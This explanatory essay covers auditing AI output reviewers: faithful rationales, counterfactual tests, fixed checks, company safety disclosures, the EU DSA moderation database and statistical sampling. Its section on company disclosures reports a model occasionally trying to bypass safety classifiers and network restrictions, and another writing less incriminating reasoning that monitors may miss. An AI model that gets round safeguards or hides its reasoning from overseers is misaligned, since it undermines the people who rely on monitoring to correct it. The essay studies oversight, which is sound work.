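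At the pharmacy, the reviewer might write, "Violates Principle 2, which prohibits doses for children under six." The verdict and the principle number are correct, but Principle 2 contains no such prohibition. An auditor who trusted the rationale would misunderstand the constitution. An invented exception would be more dangerous, such as one saying that if the parent sounds experienced, the assistant may give a dose without asking.

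A program can catch some of these inventions. The pharmacy could require the reviewer to quote the words it relies on, then search for them in the version of the constitution named in the record. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a similar check for alerts about possible money laundering. For each alert, a language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating it, and cites numbered pieces of evidence such as transactions, customer details and policy extracts. A program then checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If something is wrong, the model has to try again.

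The share of valid citations rose from 62% when the model worked without retrieved evidence to 96% with retrieval and the automatic check, and the rate of invented or misquoted policy fell from 14% to 5%. This makes the record much more accurate, but a valid citation may still have played no part in the verdict. The reviewer might quote Principle 2 correctly and still have reacted only to the letters "ml".

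### Removing the cited reason and reviewing again

A more direct test is a counterfactual check. If the reviewer cites a passage as the reason for its verdict, the auditor removes that passage and reruns the review with everything else unchanged. If the passage was the reason, the verdict should change.

The pharmacy's rationale cites the dose in the draft and the absence of the weight and strength from the conversation. The auditor can test the first reason by removing the dose, but has to add the missing information to test the second. The following changes would test the record fairly thoroughly.

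| Change | Verdict expected if the rationale is faithful | What another verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Revise | The original verdict was close to the boundary |
| Delete "You can give her 10 ml every four hours." | Pass | The reviewer objected to something else |
| Add a weight and strength for which the leaflet gives this dose | Pass | The reviewer objects to any dose, or has another objection |
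| Replace "10 ml" with "two teaspoons" | Revise | The reviewer reacted to the unit |
| Delete "Offer her plenty to drink." | Revise | The verdict depended on something the rationale omits |

The second row alone would not show that the reviewer noticed the missing facts, because a reviewer that objects to every draft containing "ml" would also pass the draft once the dose was removed. The third and fourth rows distinguish these two cases.

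Because a reviewer's verdict can vary by chance, the auditor should repeat each version. Suppose the original case gets "revise" in 19 of 20 runs, and the version with the weight and strength gets it in 2 of 20. The difference is

0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

so the missing facts had a large effect on the verdict. If the second figure were 18 of 20, the difference would be only 0.05, and the rationale would be hard to believe as a full explanation.

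Torres and colleagues measured faithfulness in a similar way. They removed an important piece of cited evidence, ran the model again, and checked whether it stopped citing the missing item and changed its rationale or decision in the expected direction. The model scored 0.39 without retrieved evidence, 0.57 with retrieval, and 0.76 after they added counterfactual checks to the system itself. With retrieval alone, 96% of the citations were valid despite the 0.57 score, so a program that checks citations would have missed most of the unfaithfulness.

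There are several reasons to doubt these scores. The transactions and alerts were synthetic, the study doesn't name the language models, and it refers to a testing protocol that is missing from the paper. The system that scored 0.76 uses counterfactual checks to select its explanations, so the measure resembles the method it evaluates. The score also combines two behaviours, one much easier than the other. The easy one is to stop citing a document that the model no longer receives.

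### What a counterfactual check can't settle

A faithful rationale can fail the check when a draft has more than one fault. The pharmacy's draft also arguably breaks Principle 3, because it doesn't tell the parent how to reach a pharmacist. If the auditor adds the weight and strength, the reviewer may still return "revise" under Principle 3, even though the missing facts were enough on their own to produce that verdict. To detect this, the auditor would have to correct each fault separately and then both together. Each additional possible reason doubles the number of versions to test, including the original, so two reasons require four versions and five require 32.

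The check can also miss reasons that nobody thought to test. Suppose the reviewer is stricter when the customer's English is poor. The reviewer won't mention this in the rationale, and the auditor won't find it by deleting the dose. The auditor would have to rewrite the parent's message in better or worse English and compare the verdicts. Changing details that seem irrelevant is therefore as useful as changing the cited ones. Torres and colleagues planned a test of this kind, reordering equivalent transactions, but didn't report the result.

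The altered case also has to be realistic. Deleting a sentence may leave an odd draft that the reviewer faults for new reasons. Torres and colleagues make the same point about financial data, where slightly changed numbers may describe a situation that would never occur.

The result applies to a new run, which may not work exactly like the logged one. The auditor needs the full text, the archived constitution, and the same reviewer model with the same settings. If the supplier has withdrawn the reviewer model, testing its replacement gives only indirect evidence about the old verdict.

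Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the verdict was right. If the reviewer invented a ban on doses for children under six and followed it consistently, changing the child's age to seven would change the verdict, and the rationale would pass the test even though the rule doesn't exist. Torres and colleagues therefore treat counterfactuals as a way to question a model's behaviour, not as proof that it is correct.

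### Letting fixed checks decide

Some of these problems disappear when ordinary code makes the decision. Suppose the pharmacy adds a program that holds back any draft matching its unit rule, such as one containing "10 ml", unless the conversation includes a weight in kilograms. The program might log "matched 10 ml, found no weight". That reason is faithful because those two checks fully determine the decision.

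Shergadwala recommends using code for every requirement that a program can verify, such as word limits, file formats and exact phrases, and reserving language models for questions of meaning and style. Wahi goes further and argues that fixed checks should have the final authority when the two disagree. A model's approval then counts as advice. For the pharmacy, the rule would be

send the draft only if F = 1 and V = 1

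where F is 1 if the draft passes the fixed checks and V is 1 if the reviewer passes it. A persuasive rationale can't turn a failed fixed check into a pass.

Wahi used this arrangement in a system that automatically edits the prompts of AI agents. Over about 50 rounds of editing, the fixed checks and test runs rejected or reversed 13 changes. A language model had approved six of these, but they made the agent worse, in one case reducing its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system found those six by running the edited prompts on labelled test cases. A pharmacy has no such labels for a parent's new question, so labelled tests would work for checking changes to the reviewer but not for judging a live reply.

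Fixed checks also catch only the faults someone anticipated, so the pharmacy's program would have the same gaps as the unit rule. Wahi listed 11 ways evaluation failed and found no fixed check for three of them. In one of those three, a judge treated a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal 36-month contract term. Weighing two faults takes judgement, which is why the language model stays in the system.

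Code can also differ from the written rules. The instructions in Wahi's system allowed up to four edits and three examples per round, but the code rejected anything over two edits or one example. A model could therefore follow its instructions and still fail a check they didn't mention. If the pharmacy changed Principle 2 but forgot to update the program, the log would record the real reason for each decision, but that reason would be based on the old rule.

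## What records from deployed review systems have shown

Most evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers chose the cases and usually had labels to check the verdicts against. A reviewer in a live product handles whatever users send, usually without labels. Public information about live review includes engineering notes, the safety reports AI companies publish with new models, and a European database in which online platforms must file their moderation decisions.

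### One check for several rules at GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is an assistant the British government built to answer questions from the public. Its developers write short notes about their design decisions, and *Output guardrails* (2024) explains why they added a check on finished answers. People who deliberately tried to make the assistant misbehave had found problems that the developers did not believe they could fix by rewriting the prompt.

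The developers chose to check each answer with a single call to GPT-4o, using one prompt that covered all the rules. They had considered making a separate call for each rule, which would have been more transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive. They had also considered training a model on a large set of artificial examples, which might have been more accurate but would have required retraining. For the pharmacy's five principles, using a single call per review would reduce the number of calls for 1,000 reviews from 5,000 to 1,000.

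The note reports "good results for accuracy" in testing and lower costs than separate calls, but gives no figures. The developers had a deadline, the start of a live pilot, and still had to assess the check's accuracy and false-positive rate. They considered missed violations acceptable while the pilot was closed to the public. They recognised that a complex prompt might make the check less reliable, and *SafePyramid* later found this to be the case for rules with exceptions.

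In the first version, the user received the same message whichever rule the answer had broken. This was simpler to build but made a wrongly blocked answer harder to dispute. The note records a design choice and no verdicts on particular answers, so an outsider can't use it to calculate how often the check blocked an answer.

### What AI companies disclose

OpenAI has described a larger system, in which fast classifiers select which content its Safety Reasoner checks. It designs these classifiers for high recall and uses them for both biology and self-harm. Safety Reasoner also checks generated images and videos from Sora 2 step by step, and can block them in real time.

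Safety reasoning has used up to 16% of OpenAI's compute in some launches, but that figure does not measure the share of outputs OpenAI reviews. OpenAI also says it often launches a model with stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. If a model's block rate falls in the months after its release, a looser policy may be the cause rather than better behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports results that are similarly hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, Astra's lower count could partly reflect missed cases.

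Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching 40%. OpenAI reports other tests in which Astra respected restrictions better than Sol, so a real improvement is plausible. But the overview gives no error rates for the monitors and no individual decision records, so an outsider can't tell how much of the fall in flags comes from better behavior.

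In its September 2026 safety report (system card) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its classifiers for cyber misuse will continue to block some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin. It expects fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

*Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites Anthropic's claim that the classifiers for Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often than before. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 42% to 5%. That is good news for users with legitimate questions, but a trigger rate combines correct and mistaken flags. Since switching the classifiers off would also have lowered the rate, the drop alone does not show that they became more accurate.

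Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete the user's task. Like the flag rate from the shadow deployment in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this figure excludes anything the monitoring missed.

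### A public database of moderation decisions

The largest public collection of logged moderation decisions covers users' posts, not the outputs of AI models. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must give the user a statement of reasons and send it to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened on 25 September 2023. The AI Act also requires logging, but the companies keep the logs.

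A user may post an AI-generated picture, and the platform can mark it as "synthetic media", but the decision is still about the post. The database therefore provides no direct evidence about how well a reviewer judges a chatbot's replies. It is relevant because a statement of reasons resembles a decision record, and researchers can see what companies wrote when the law required them to publish hundreds of millions of such statements.

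The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields that platforms fill in. Several of the pharmacy's fields have no close equivalent.

| The pharmacy's decision record | The European database |
|---|---|
| Customer's message and output | Only the type of content, such as "video" or "text" |
| Time of the verdict | Dates without a time of day |
| Trigger and score | Whether the case came from a notice or the platform's own initiative, and whether detection was automated; no score |
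| Constitution and version | Whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's terms, with a reference to the rule; a link to the rule is optional |
| Reviewer and settings | Whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated |
| Verdict | The restriction imposed; no entry for a post left alone |
| Rationale | Free text describing the facts and explaining the violation |

Platforms must also keep personal data out of their statements, which protects users but rules out publishing most posts in full. According to the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), statements are searchable for 180 days and after that are available only in large daily files.

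### What outsiders have learned

Researchers began auditing the DSA Transparency Database within months of its launch. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) covered all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days.

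Platforms filed about 1.49 billion statements in those 100 days, and Google Shopping filed 67.8% of them. Most of the logged decisions were therefore about product listings, although public debate about moderation mostly concerns social media. Among the social media platforms, TikTok filed 1.36 statements per logged-in user and Instagram filed 0.03.

Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements in the database cited the platform's own terms of service as the basis for the decision, and 0.2% cited illegality. The database resembles a log of reviews against a constitution in that the company usually writes the rules, applies them and records the result.

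The statements also show large differences between platforms in speed and automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn acted within seven days of a post's creation in about 90% of its statements, while Pinterest took more than 30 days in about 71%. TikTok marked 92% of its decisions as automated in both detection and decision, and X marked none as automated in either.

The figures for speed are easy to misread because the "content date" for a suspended account may be the day the user registered, which makes a quick decision about an old account look slow. Kaushal and colleagues also reported an average delay of 457.9 days for content posted before the database opened and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. They suggest that maturing practices or preparation for the new law may explain the improvement.

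Much of that difference comes from how they divided the posts. A post from before 25 September that a platform removed in mid-November was at least seven weeks old. A post from after 25 September could be at most about nine weeks old by the end of the sample. The older group would therefore have had a much longer average delay even if the platforms had not changed their practices.

*Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from the same eight platforms, is more favourable to the database. It concludes that, despite its shortcomings, the database gives researchers and civil society a technically sophisticated tool that supplements older forms of transparency. That seems fair on volume, since earlier public reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

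### Reasons that explain very little

The law requires clear and specific reasons, but most of the written explanations that Kaushal and colleagues read were templates. Google Shopping used the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok described the facts in 98.5% of its statements with one sentence saying that the decision followed the company's own investigations. Facebook and Instagram each used two sentences, one saying that the content violated the terms of use and the other saying that the account did.

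AliExpress was an exception. It told some sellers that they had chosen the wrong brand name for a product, or that a product looked too much like a particular logo. Such reasons let a seller correct the listing or dispute the decision. They also show that a platform can write specific explanations for a very large number of decisions.

Platforms often leave optional fields empty. The link to the relevant rule was missing from 99.9% of the statements in Kaushal and colleagues' sample. None of the eight social media platforms filled in the language of the content, and the field for additional categories was almost unused. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other", because the company had not finished matching its own categories to the Commission's.

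The database's design causes some of the gaps. By law, a statement must include information on how users can contest a decision, but Kaushal and colleagues found no field for this. The current list of content types also has no option for accounts, and neither did the list used until 2025. Facebook and Instagram therefore file most of their statements under "other" and label the target as an account.

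*Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) assessed the database against its three legal aims of transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring of illegal content, and concluded that it falls short. Nearly half of the platforms the study analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the required category, according to a summary of the study in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026).

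The category can be ambiguous. In the original format, a platform that removed a nude picture could file it under pornography or under "scope of platform service", a broad category that included nudity. If two platforms used different labels, researchers couldn't tell whether the platforms had removed different kinds of picture or labelled the same kind differently.

On 1 July 2025 the Commission dropped the pornography category from the list, which had been the most common one for Pinterest and X, and renamed "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Older statements keep their old labels, so a plot of categories over several years will show changes in July 2025 that may not reflect any change in what platforms removed.

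Ranucci and colleagues argue that the new list still has a basic fault, because any post that breaks a specific rule in a platform's terms also violates those terms and so fits the catch-all category. It is as if the pharmacy added a sixth principle, "Break no other rule of the chain", which the reviewer could cite whenever a draft gave the wrong dose. The official subcategories also overlap, because the catch-all includes age restrictions and the category for protecting minors includes age restrictions concerning minors.

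The study also used GPT-4.1 to match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the 17 categories. The catch-all category received 21.4% of the matches and often appeared alongside a more specific one. These matches are weaker evidence than the overlap in the published list, which anyone can check. On a sample of 75 passages, only about 30% of the model's matches to specific categories agreed with those of the single human annotator.

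Their paper also misreports the 99.8% figure from Kaushal and colleagues. The figure is the share of statements that cite the terms of service as the ground for the decision, not the share filed under the catch-all category. Ground and category are separate fields, so a statement can cite the terms of service and still have a specific category, such as scams.

### When the database and the platforms' reports disagree

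Large platforms also publish periodic transparency reports with their moderation totals. The reports and the database should describe the same activity, so Trujillo and colleagues checked them against each other.

They found the worst conflicts at X. Its report listed about 2.05 million actions in 54 days, but X filed only 466,400 statements in the first 100 days of the database. In the report, X attributed 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts to automation, yet it declared in every statement that it had used no automation. X also claimed to have acted on every item the day it appeared, which is hard to believe without automation. It labelled 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, so a count of AI-generated content removals based on these statements would be meaningless.

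Other discrepancies may have milder explanations. TikTok reported removing 45% of non-advertising content automatically, compared with 95% in the database, but the figures cover periods that only partly overlap. Facebook reported that automated systems had removed about 94% of the content it took down, yet it marked no decision in the database as fully automated. Meta, its owner, may count a decision as partly automated because people check the system's accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with this classification because nobody intervenes in the individual decision.

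To make the reports easier to compare, the European Commission required platforms to use common templates from July 2025 (*Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first of these reports with 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table below shows how many restrictions platforms imposed under their terms and on their own initiative.

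| Platform | Restrictions in the database | Restrictions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
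| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The report's count of restrictions on YouTube content, excluding advertisements, is more than 170 times the database's. An auditor with only the database would have concluded that YouTube rarely acted on users' videos and comments.

Different labels can explain only part of Snapchat's gap. In the database, Snapchat attributed 1.76 million restrictions to notices from people who considered the content illegal, but its report listed only 2,961 such restrictions. If all the notice-based statements were counted as own-initiative decisions, the database's own-initiative total would rise to 2.45 million, still far below the 19.79 million in the report.

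The report and the database differ by less than 2% in their counts of restrictions on YouTube advertisements, but the report attributes a much larger share of those restrictions to automation. Even if every figure agreed, the same company would have supplied both sets, and a decision it omitted from its internal log would probably be missing from both.

Many statements also arrived late, although the law requires platforms to submit them without undue delay. In the same half-year, X filed nothing on 52 days, and its median delay between decision and submission was 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat had median delays of about zero, so timely filing is possible, though both file far fewer statements than TikTok.

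Some gaps could come from the submission process. Platforms can send up to 100 statements together, and if one contains an error, the database rejects the whole batch, which the platform must then correct and resend. A fault in the platform's software could therefore lose many statements at once. The audits don't establish how often this happens.

### What the statements leave out

None of the audits could show whether the platforms made the right decisions. In a statement, TikTok might say that it removed a video for harassment, but the researcher can't watch the video. A regulator with internal access could use the platform's identifier to find the original case, but the database doesn't give outsiders that access.

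The statements also exclude posts that a platform never examined or examined and left alone. A researcher therefore can't calculate recall, because missed violations are absent, or the false-positive rate, because most acceptable posts are absent. The difference between TikTok's 1.36 statements per user and Instagram's 0.03 could reflect different numbers of violations, stricter rules at TikTok, better detection or more complete filing. With millions of statements, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the sample size doesn't help a researcher choose among the others.

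The new transparency reports provide some of the missing information, because platforms must include the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Most of the figures are above 90%, but for user content YouTube reports an accuracy of 98.92%, a precision of 86.35% and a recall of 0.15%.

These figures can all be true if violations are rare. If YouTube calculated them from the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts were violations. In a million posts, about 10,800 would be violations, and the system would catch 16. It would classify 98.9% of the posts correctly, as would a system that flagged nothing.

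YouTube reports a recall of 0.15%. That would be remarkably poor for a company that reports nearly 30 million restrictions in six months, so YouTube may have used an unusual definition or made an error. Facebook reports a recall of 52% and an accuracy that rounds to 100%. Other platforms claim recall above 90%, but Trujillo and colleagues could not check those claims because the database does not include missed violations.

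## What an auditor can and cannot estimate from the log

An auditor with full access to the pharmacy's log can learn more than the researchers who studied the European database, because the log can include the texts as well as the verdicts. But both the log and the database contain verdicts only on what someone reviewed.

In the earlier example, the trigger sent 50,000 of 1,000,000 outputs to the reviewer, which flagged 1,212. Of those flags, 720 were real violations and 492 were false alarms.

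### Verification bias

Suppose pharmacists re-judge all 50,000 reviewed outputs without making a mistake. They find 800 violations, 720 of which the reviewer caught, and report a recall of 90%. The system's true recall is 72%, because another 200 violations never reached the reviewer. Their precision of 59% (720 of 1,212 flagged outputs) is correct for the system, since they checked every flagged output. Their false-positive rate of 1% is too high for the system, because it counts only the acceptable outputs that reached the reviewer. The rate across all acceptable outputs is 0.05%.

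Medical researchers call this error *verification bias*. It arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination than patients with a negative one. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unexamined patients makes a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears) look too low.

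Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 of the 40 patients with normal scans had cancer, then about 50 of all 400 did. Scaling up the abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 cancers, so the scan's sensitivity is about 67/117, or 57%.

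Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. An AI company makes the same mistake if it presents its reviewer's recall on reviewed traffic as the recall of the whole system.

### Sampling the outputs that nobody reviewed

The remedy is to judge a random sample of the 950,000 unreviewed outputs. If the pharmacists judge n of them and find x violations, their estimate of the number missed is

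M = 950,000 · x / n

and their estimate of overall recall is 720 / (800 + M). With a sample of 10,000, each violation they find stands for 95. Since 200 of the 950,000 outputs are violations, the sample will contain 2.1 on average, and the result depends heavily on chance.

| Violations in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed by the trigger | Estimated overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
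| 0 | 12% | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 26% | 95 | 80% |
| 2 | 27% | 190 | 73% |
| 3 | 19% | 285 | 66% |
| 4 | 10% | 380 | 61% |

A sample can contain no violations even when the trigger has missed some. If an auditor finds none in a sample of n outputs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n (the rule of three). For a sample of 10,000 outputs, this bound is about 0.0003, so the trigger could still have missed about 285 violations. The pharmacists should therefore report that recall is probably at least 66%, not that it is 90%.

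Published medical results have this weakness too. Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a cervical cancer screening test in 435 participants, 122 of whom had the definitive examination. The study reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias. No participant had a negative test and a positive examination, but a single such case would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

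The estimate becomes more precise only slowly as the sample grows. To be 95% sure of estimating the number missed to within about 20%, the pharmacists would have to judge roughly 310,000 unreviewed outputs. At one minute each, that would take more than 5,000 hours, compared with 167 hours for a sample of 10,000.

### Using the trigger score to reduce the work

The log can make the sample more efficient if it records a trigger score for every output. In the earlier table of thresholds, the 150,000 outputs that scored just below the threshold contained 150 of the missed violations, and the other 800,000 contained 50. The pharmacists can draw 5,000 outputs at random from each group and weight the results by group size:

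M = 150,000 · (a / 5,000) + 800,000 · (b / 5,000) = 30a + 160b

Here a and b are the numbers of violations found in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring samples. On average, the pharmacists will find 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second, which gives the correct total of 200. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance, falls from about 138 to 112. About 6,600 outputs chosen this way give as precise an estimate as 10,000 chosen from the whole. The standard error would fall further if the trigger score separated violations from acceptable outputs more sharply.

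Violations are easier to find in the higher-scoring group, but an estimate based only on that group would leave out violations that the trigger missed entirely, such as a dangerous "two teaspoons" with a score of 0.02. Each violation found in the lower-scoring sample adds 160 to the estimate, so that group is worth sampling too.

A simulation by Cronin and Vickers supports this. They generated 5,000 patients and gave about 10% of them the definitive examination, then estimated the test's AUC, whose true value was 0.750. When they examined 34% of the patients in the highest tenth of test scores and only 0.6% in the lowest, the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. When they spread the same number of examinations more evenly, from 14.4% in the highest tenth to 6.4% in the lowest, the range narrowed to 0.677–0.820.

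The weights are valid only if the pharmacists choose outputs at random within each group. If they add cases that customers complained about or skip conversations that look tedious, each violation they find no longer represents a known number of others. They also need the text of every sampled output. A chain that keeps only a random 1% of its unflagged texts would have about 8,000 from the lower-scoring group but only 1,500 from the higher-scoring one, so it would have to choose its audit sample before deleting the rest.

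### Agreement beyond chance

These calculations assume that a pharmacist can tell whether an output is a violation. To test this, two pharmacists can judge the same outputs independently. Cohen's kappa corrects their raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when violations are rare:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of outputs on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags an output. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

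Suppose each pharmacist flags 100 of 1,000 drafts, and both flag the same 50. They agree on those 50 and on the 850 that neither flagged, so p_o is 0.90. Expected chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had flagged half of the drafts and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80.

A low kappa can therefore reflect either poor agreement or very few violations. *SpecEval* (2025) asked people to judge 60 model responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Kappa was low, which *SpecEval* attributes to most of the responses complying. It therefore compares kappas with each other, and finds that people agreed with model judges at least as well as with other people. An auditor should publish the full counts along with kappa, so that readers can see which explanation is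 more likely.

### Principles that leave the answer open

Judges disagree even when they read the same document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full Model Spec and asked them to judge 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges after correcting for chance, was 0.42.

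An auditor could therefore report a problem rate of 36% or 48% for the same responses, depending on the judge. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the document rather than carelessness. In one case, a user asked for a step-by-step account of how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified educational example. One judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, accepted the response, but another, o3, treated it as financial advice without the necessary disclaimer.

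Zhang and colleagues wrote their test questions to force a choice between two worthwhile aims, so disagreement in ordinary traffic is probably lower. But He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, also found frequent disagreement in conversations from real users. Five models judged 1,000 conversations under each of 56 rules adapted from a constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in more than 85% of them.

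They then borrowed a solution from law by telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, such instructions generally made the verdicts more consistent, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. The pharmacy's Principle 3 also needs an instruction, because a narrow reading of "individual medical judgement" might cover only diagnosis and treatment plans, while a broad reading covers any dose for a particular child. An instruction would make the verdicts more uniform but not necessarily correct, since five judges can agree on a bad reading.

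Principles can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) took pairs of responses from two public datasets and had GPT-4o decide which response each of 21 principles favoured. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In others, no principle favoured either. Adding principles would settle some of the undecided pairs but would probably also create new conflicts.

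### The Coverage Trilemma

People disagree about how to resolve conflicts between values. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) had 1,649 participants in the United States choose between two possible AI responses in each of ten scenarios, which set safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity against each other in pairs. The majority ranged from 52% to 74% across the scenarios. Even with a 74% majority, two participants picked at random would make the same choice only about 62% of the time.

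The researchers gave the same scenarios to models from six families. The 23 models that answered consistently enough often agreed with one another more than people did. In a scenario about replacing chemotherapy with an alternative treatment, 62% of participants and 99% of the models' answers favored the response that put honesty first. On three scenarios, most model answers went against the human majority. Model judges may therefore agree closely because they share the same defaults, not because the question has a clear answer.

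The trilemma in the title is that a developer generally can't give every user the best available match, treat groups with different priorities equally well, and keep its range of models small all at once. In one calculation, Mitic and colleagues replaced the 23 models with three, one putting safety first, one honesty and one autonomy. The average mismatch with users' priorities fell from 0.140 to 0.032, but for people who cared most about equity it rose from 0.175 to 0.215.

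The study measured preferences and default behaviour, not the wording of any constitution, and participants in other countries might have answered differently. Still, it suggests why a better-written constitution would not end every dispute. Under Principle 2, a hurried parent has to answer questions before she gets a dose. The pharmacy has good reasons for putting caution ahead of convenience, but that is still a choice, and an audit against the constitution counts departures from it without assessing whether it was right.

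A compliance verdict also doesn't cover everything that makes a reply good. When a user asked for help building a weapon for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused, and the judges rated all the replies compliant. Only some of the replies offered safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and a log of "pass" verdicts would not show which ones.

### The people who do the judging

The auditor is also a source of error. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They found that proposals for human oversight rarely state who should review a decision, what evidence the reviewer should see, and what authority the reviewer has to overrule the system. Most of the literature, they found, argues for safeguards without measuring whether they work.

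People sometimes judge the same case differently the second time. Mitic and colleagues showed every participant each scenario twice, with the two options in reverse order. Depending on the scenario, 11.5% to 26.7% of participants changed their choice. They were stating preferences, with no right answer, so a pharmacist checking a dose should be more consistent, but the result is a reason to give auditors some cases twice.

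*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* also measured how often human annotators went against the principles when every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one. They did so in 28.9% of these cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets cases like these as annotators misreading or ignoring the text. That seems too harsh, because the annotators did not have these 21 principles. In the first dataset, Anthropic let them use their own intuitions about harm. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some of the principles implied.

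A pharmacist who sees the reviewer's verdict first may accept it without checking, a tendency known as automation bias. A rationale can make this worse by supplying a reason to agree. An auditor who reads that a reply "asks for both missing facts and gives no dose" may check only those points and miss another mistake.

The chain can measure how seeing the reviewer's verdicts and rationales affects its own pharmacists. Suppose one group judges 10,000 of the reviewer's passes with the verdicts hidden and finds 16 violations, while a similar group sees the verdicts and rationales for the same outputs and finds 8. Scaled up to all of the reviewer's passes, the first result implies about 80 missed violations and the second about 40. The reviewer's recall on the outputs it received would appear to be 90% or 95%, depending only on what the pharmacists could see.

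When violations are rare, small labelling errors can also distort the estimate badly. If a pharmacist wrongly marks one acceptable output in a thousand as a violation, a sample of 10,000 unreviewed outputs will produce about 10 false violations along with the 2 real ones. The estimate of missed violations then rises to 1,140, and overall recall appears to be 37%. A second pharmacist can correct most of this error by checking just those 12 outputs. That check won't find violations the first pharmacist overlooked, and such oversights are likely to be more common after several hours of reading routine replies.

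### Is an auditable system a safer one?

Supporters of auditability argue that a record lets people find, contest and correct mistakes. If the log shows that the reviewer passed the 10 ml draft, the chain can contact the parent, find other customers who received similar replies and improve Principle 2. Without a record, the mistake could continue for months. The benefit is real, but Chaturvedi and colleagues describe transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence". Someone must read the record and have the power to act on it.

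The accounting scholar Michael Power is more sceptical. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argues that audits often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that a successful audit can then substitute for evidence of quality. The pharmacy could easily pass such an audit with a complete log, showing the right constitution and a verdict for every escalated draft, while more than a quarter of violations still reach customers.

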